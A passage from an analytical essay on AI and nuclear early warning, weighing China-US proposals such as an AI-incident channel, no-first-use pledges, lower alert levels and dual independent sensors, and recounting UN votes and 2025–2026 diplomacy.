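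China would also have a reason to stay silent. News that a radar centre is out of action would reassure a nervous recipient, but it would also be very useful to one about to attack. The more serious the crisis, the harder it would be to send such a message. The recipient also has to answer. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

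The channel would do little about a false missile alarm. An officer who believes the alarm is real has no reason to use a channel for AI anomalies. If she did suspect an error, someone would still have to complete the template and get it approved and translated, and the leaders in the 30-minute example had only 14 minutes to decide. The reply would come from the suspected attacker, and it would have to reach the right people. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews.

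The channel could reduce the danger Xiao Qian describes, that governments will read a system failure as a hostile act. She too recommends better communication about serious AI incidents. Qi cautions, however, that a rational understanding of shared risks cannot fully break a cycle in which each side's suspicion feeds the other's.

He also suggests that the two countries might one day share limited information on testing and algorithm safety. That could show each side that the other takes errors seriously. But detailed test results would reveal which inputs a model gets wrong, and an adversary could use those inputs to fool it.

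### A few hours to check a recording

Dong Ting of CISS proposes adding a procedure to the existing crisis channels between China and the United States. When AI-generated content played a part in a major incident, the two governments would have a few hours to consult and examine suspected fakes before either made a policy response.

Dong also takes the hotline as her model. During the Cuban missile crisis, she writes, a key letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy took almost 12 hours to decode after it arrived. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and first used it formally during the Six-Day War of 1967, then again in 1971 and 1973. Dong argues that the link gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react, though it settled none of the underlying disputes. Today a leader can hardly tell an angry public to wait for the investigation, but an agreed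 procedure might give them political cover to do so.

A few hours would have been enough to check the hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008, but that is far too long for a missile alarm. Three hours is six times the flight time of an ICBM, so a country that planned to launch before impact would have to decide long before verification ended.

The procedure could still help if the fake came before the alarm. A fake recording of a general planning a first strike could make leaders expect an attack and more readily believe the next alarm. If the two governments exposed the fake first, leaders could more easily doubt an accidental alarm.

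Dong suggests two longer-term measures. First, China and the United States could make their content labels compatible, so that each could read where the other's AI-generated video came from and whether anyone had altered it. This would help with material made by ordinary users of commercial tools, but a missing label would prove little, because a hostile intelligence service could use a tool that adds no label. Second, both governments could publish more authoritative records in machine-readable form, which would give AI systems a better source than low-quality web content. Both measures could improve the background reports that make a warning seem more or less plausible, though neither would affect a missile sensor.

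### No first use and lower alert levels

China officially prefers promises about the use of nuclear weapons. Qi writes that no first use, or a mutual pledge, could add stability if AI made retaliatory forces easier to destroy. According to Niu, China proposed at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the five recognised nuclear powers adopt a treaty or political statement on mutual no first use.

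Niu also explains that Beijing has shown less interest in technical safeguards because it wants to discuss the "root cause" of nuclear risks, while Washington prefers to discuss how to manage particular scenarios. Some Chinese experts compare the American approach to a seat belt that lets the United States feel safer while it behaves recklessly towards China. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for encounters between ships and aircraft, but much less so for false alarms. Better relations would not have prevented the chip failure that caused the false alarm in June 1980, though they would have made the alarm harder to believe.

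A mutual no-first-use pledge would work mainly by making leaders think an attack was less likely. In the earlier example, if they trusted the pledge enough to lower their estimate of the chance of an attack during the crisis week from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the chance that a single-sensor alarm was real would fall from 34 per cent to about 5 per cent. The number of false alarms would stay the same. But leaders are least likely to trust such a pledge in a crisis, and the United States has never accepted a no-first-use policy, partly because its allies rely on its nuclear protection.

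The pledge also does nothing to stop leaders from launching if they believe a false warning. A promise to launch only after a nuclear explosion would rule out such a launch, whether the warning came from bad data, a spoofed sensor or an officer who trusted the machine. To make that promise, China would have to give up the early warning counterstrike and rely on the forces that could survive an attack.

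Lower alert levels would achieve much of this without anyone having to trust a promise, since a country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles cannot launch them during a half-hour alarm. Removing target data from missiles, as China and Russia agreed to do in 1994, gives far less protection because crews can restore it within minutes.

India has sponsored a UN resolution on hair-trigger alerts since 1998. At the General Assembly in October 2026, it again called for lower alert levels and said it was prepared to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

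The usual objection is that both sides would rush to reload in a crisis. If one country needed six hours to load its warheads and the other needed twelve, the faster one would be ready six hours before the other. Mobile missiles and other forces that are hard to find make this less dangerous, because the slower country could still retaliate later. Verification is also a problem, since satellite images cannot show whether a closed silo holds an armed missile. China could lower its alert level on its own, but it has reportedly loaded missiles into more than 100 silos, which suggests that it is raising its alert level instead.

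### Independent sensors and disclosure

Nuclear states could also promise one another to follow dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. This would directly reduce false alarms as long as the two sensors' errors were independent. To keep them independent, the rule would also have to require separate AI models, training data and displays. An intruder would then have to deceive both systems consistently, and an officer inclined to trust one model would see when the other disagreed.

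Waiting for radar used up ten of the leaders' 14 minutes in the 30-minute example. A government is therefore likely to keep the sensor rule under pressure only if it is also willing to wait out an attack, so the rule and a less hurried posture work better together than either does alone.

For the less visible uses of AI, Shanahan recommends that American officials map how AI could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely ways to the most dangerous, and disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would let a leader ask how much of a report came from a model. But she may start to overlook disclosure notices if nearly every report eventually carries one.

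He also calls for red teaming, in which a friendly team tries to make a system fail. This could reveal ways to spoof the system and, if officers took part, show them examples of the AI giving wrong answers with high confidence. In the student experiment described earlier, a single obvious failure during practice seemed to remove the bias. This training would have to run on separate equipment, because the alarm of November 1979 began when exercise data got into the live system.

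The table assumes that governments actually carry out each proposal.

| Proposal | False alarms | Automation bias | Deception | Lack of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of the launch decision | As many, but no automatic launch | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Risk assessment at each step | Fewer | Less | Easier to detect | May take extra minutes |
| Channel for AI anomalies | Helps only if someone suspects an error | No effect | Helps explain intrusions | Too slow for a missile alarm |
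| A few hours to verify content | Makes them less believable if a fake came first | No effect | Exposes fake recordings | Helps only before a missile alarm |
| Launching only after an explosion, or lower alert | About as many, but far less dangerous | Less dangerous | Less dangerous | Removes most of the deadline |
| Two independent sensors | Far fewer | Less, if officers see both readings | Much harder | Takes extra minutes |

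### What governments have agreed

Official commitments are much less specific than the experts' proposals. China's November 2025 arms control white paper discusses human control in general terms but sets no rule for assessing warnings. Qi cites the white paper for the view that AI is a new field of global governance and that the major countries should help write widely accepted rules for it.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution with more specific language. The resolution demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems themselves, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies on how they will ensure this, and expresses concern about automation bias, intrusion and shorter response times. It therefore covers warning much better than the 2024 statement does, though it does not define control or oversight and is not legally binding.

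The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises their reasons. Russia said the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Sun's opposition to a complete ban is close to the position of his own government and several of its rivals.

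China's abstention on the NC3 resolution suggests that Beijing was unwilling to endorse a demand covering the whole command system as well as the launch decision. It does not mean that China rejects human control, since the resolution approvingly cites China's own 2024 statement with Washington. The resolution put its subject on the agenda for the General Assembly's 2026 session. The Assembly also adopted a more general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, and the United Nations does not list China among the countries that opposed it or abstained.

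China and the United States resumed talks on AI in 2026, after one round in Geneva in May 2024. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that officials had discussed AI during consultations on trade and the economy.

Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

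In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents.

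This resembles Qi's proposal in outline. But Qi's channel would also help the two sides establish the scope of an incident, using a template they had agreed on beforehand. Bessent described no such template, and his remarks about testing before release suggest he was thinking mainly of commercial models. A channel run by economic officials could pass on news of a dangerous model, but it would help in a nuclear crisis only if it also connected to the people assessing the warning.

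Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. His statement is broader than the 2024 wording, but the Chinese account does not mention nuclear weapons. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear theory, strategic stability means neither side has a reason to strike first or build up its arsenal, but here the phrase covers the whole relationship, including trade.

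The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the talks in Shenzhen produced no major breakthrough. They followed new American restrictions on technology exports to China. Xi and Trump were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
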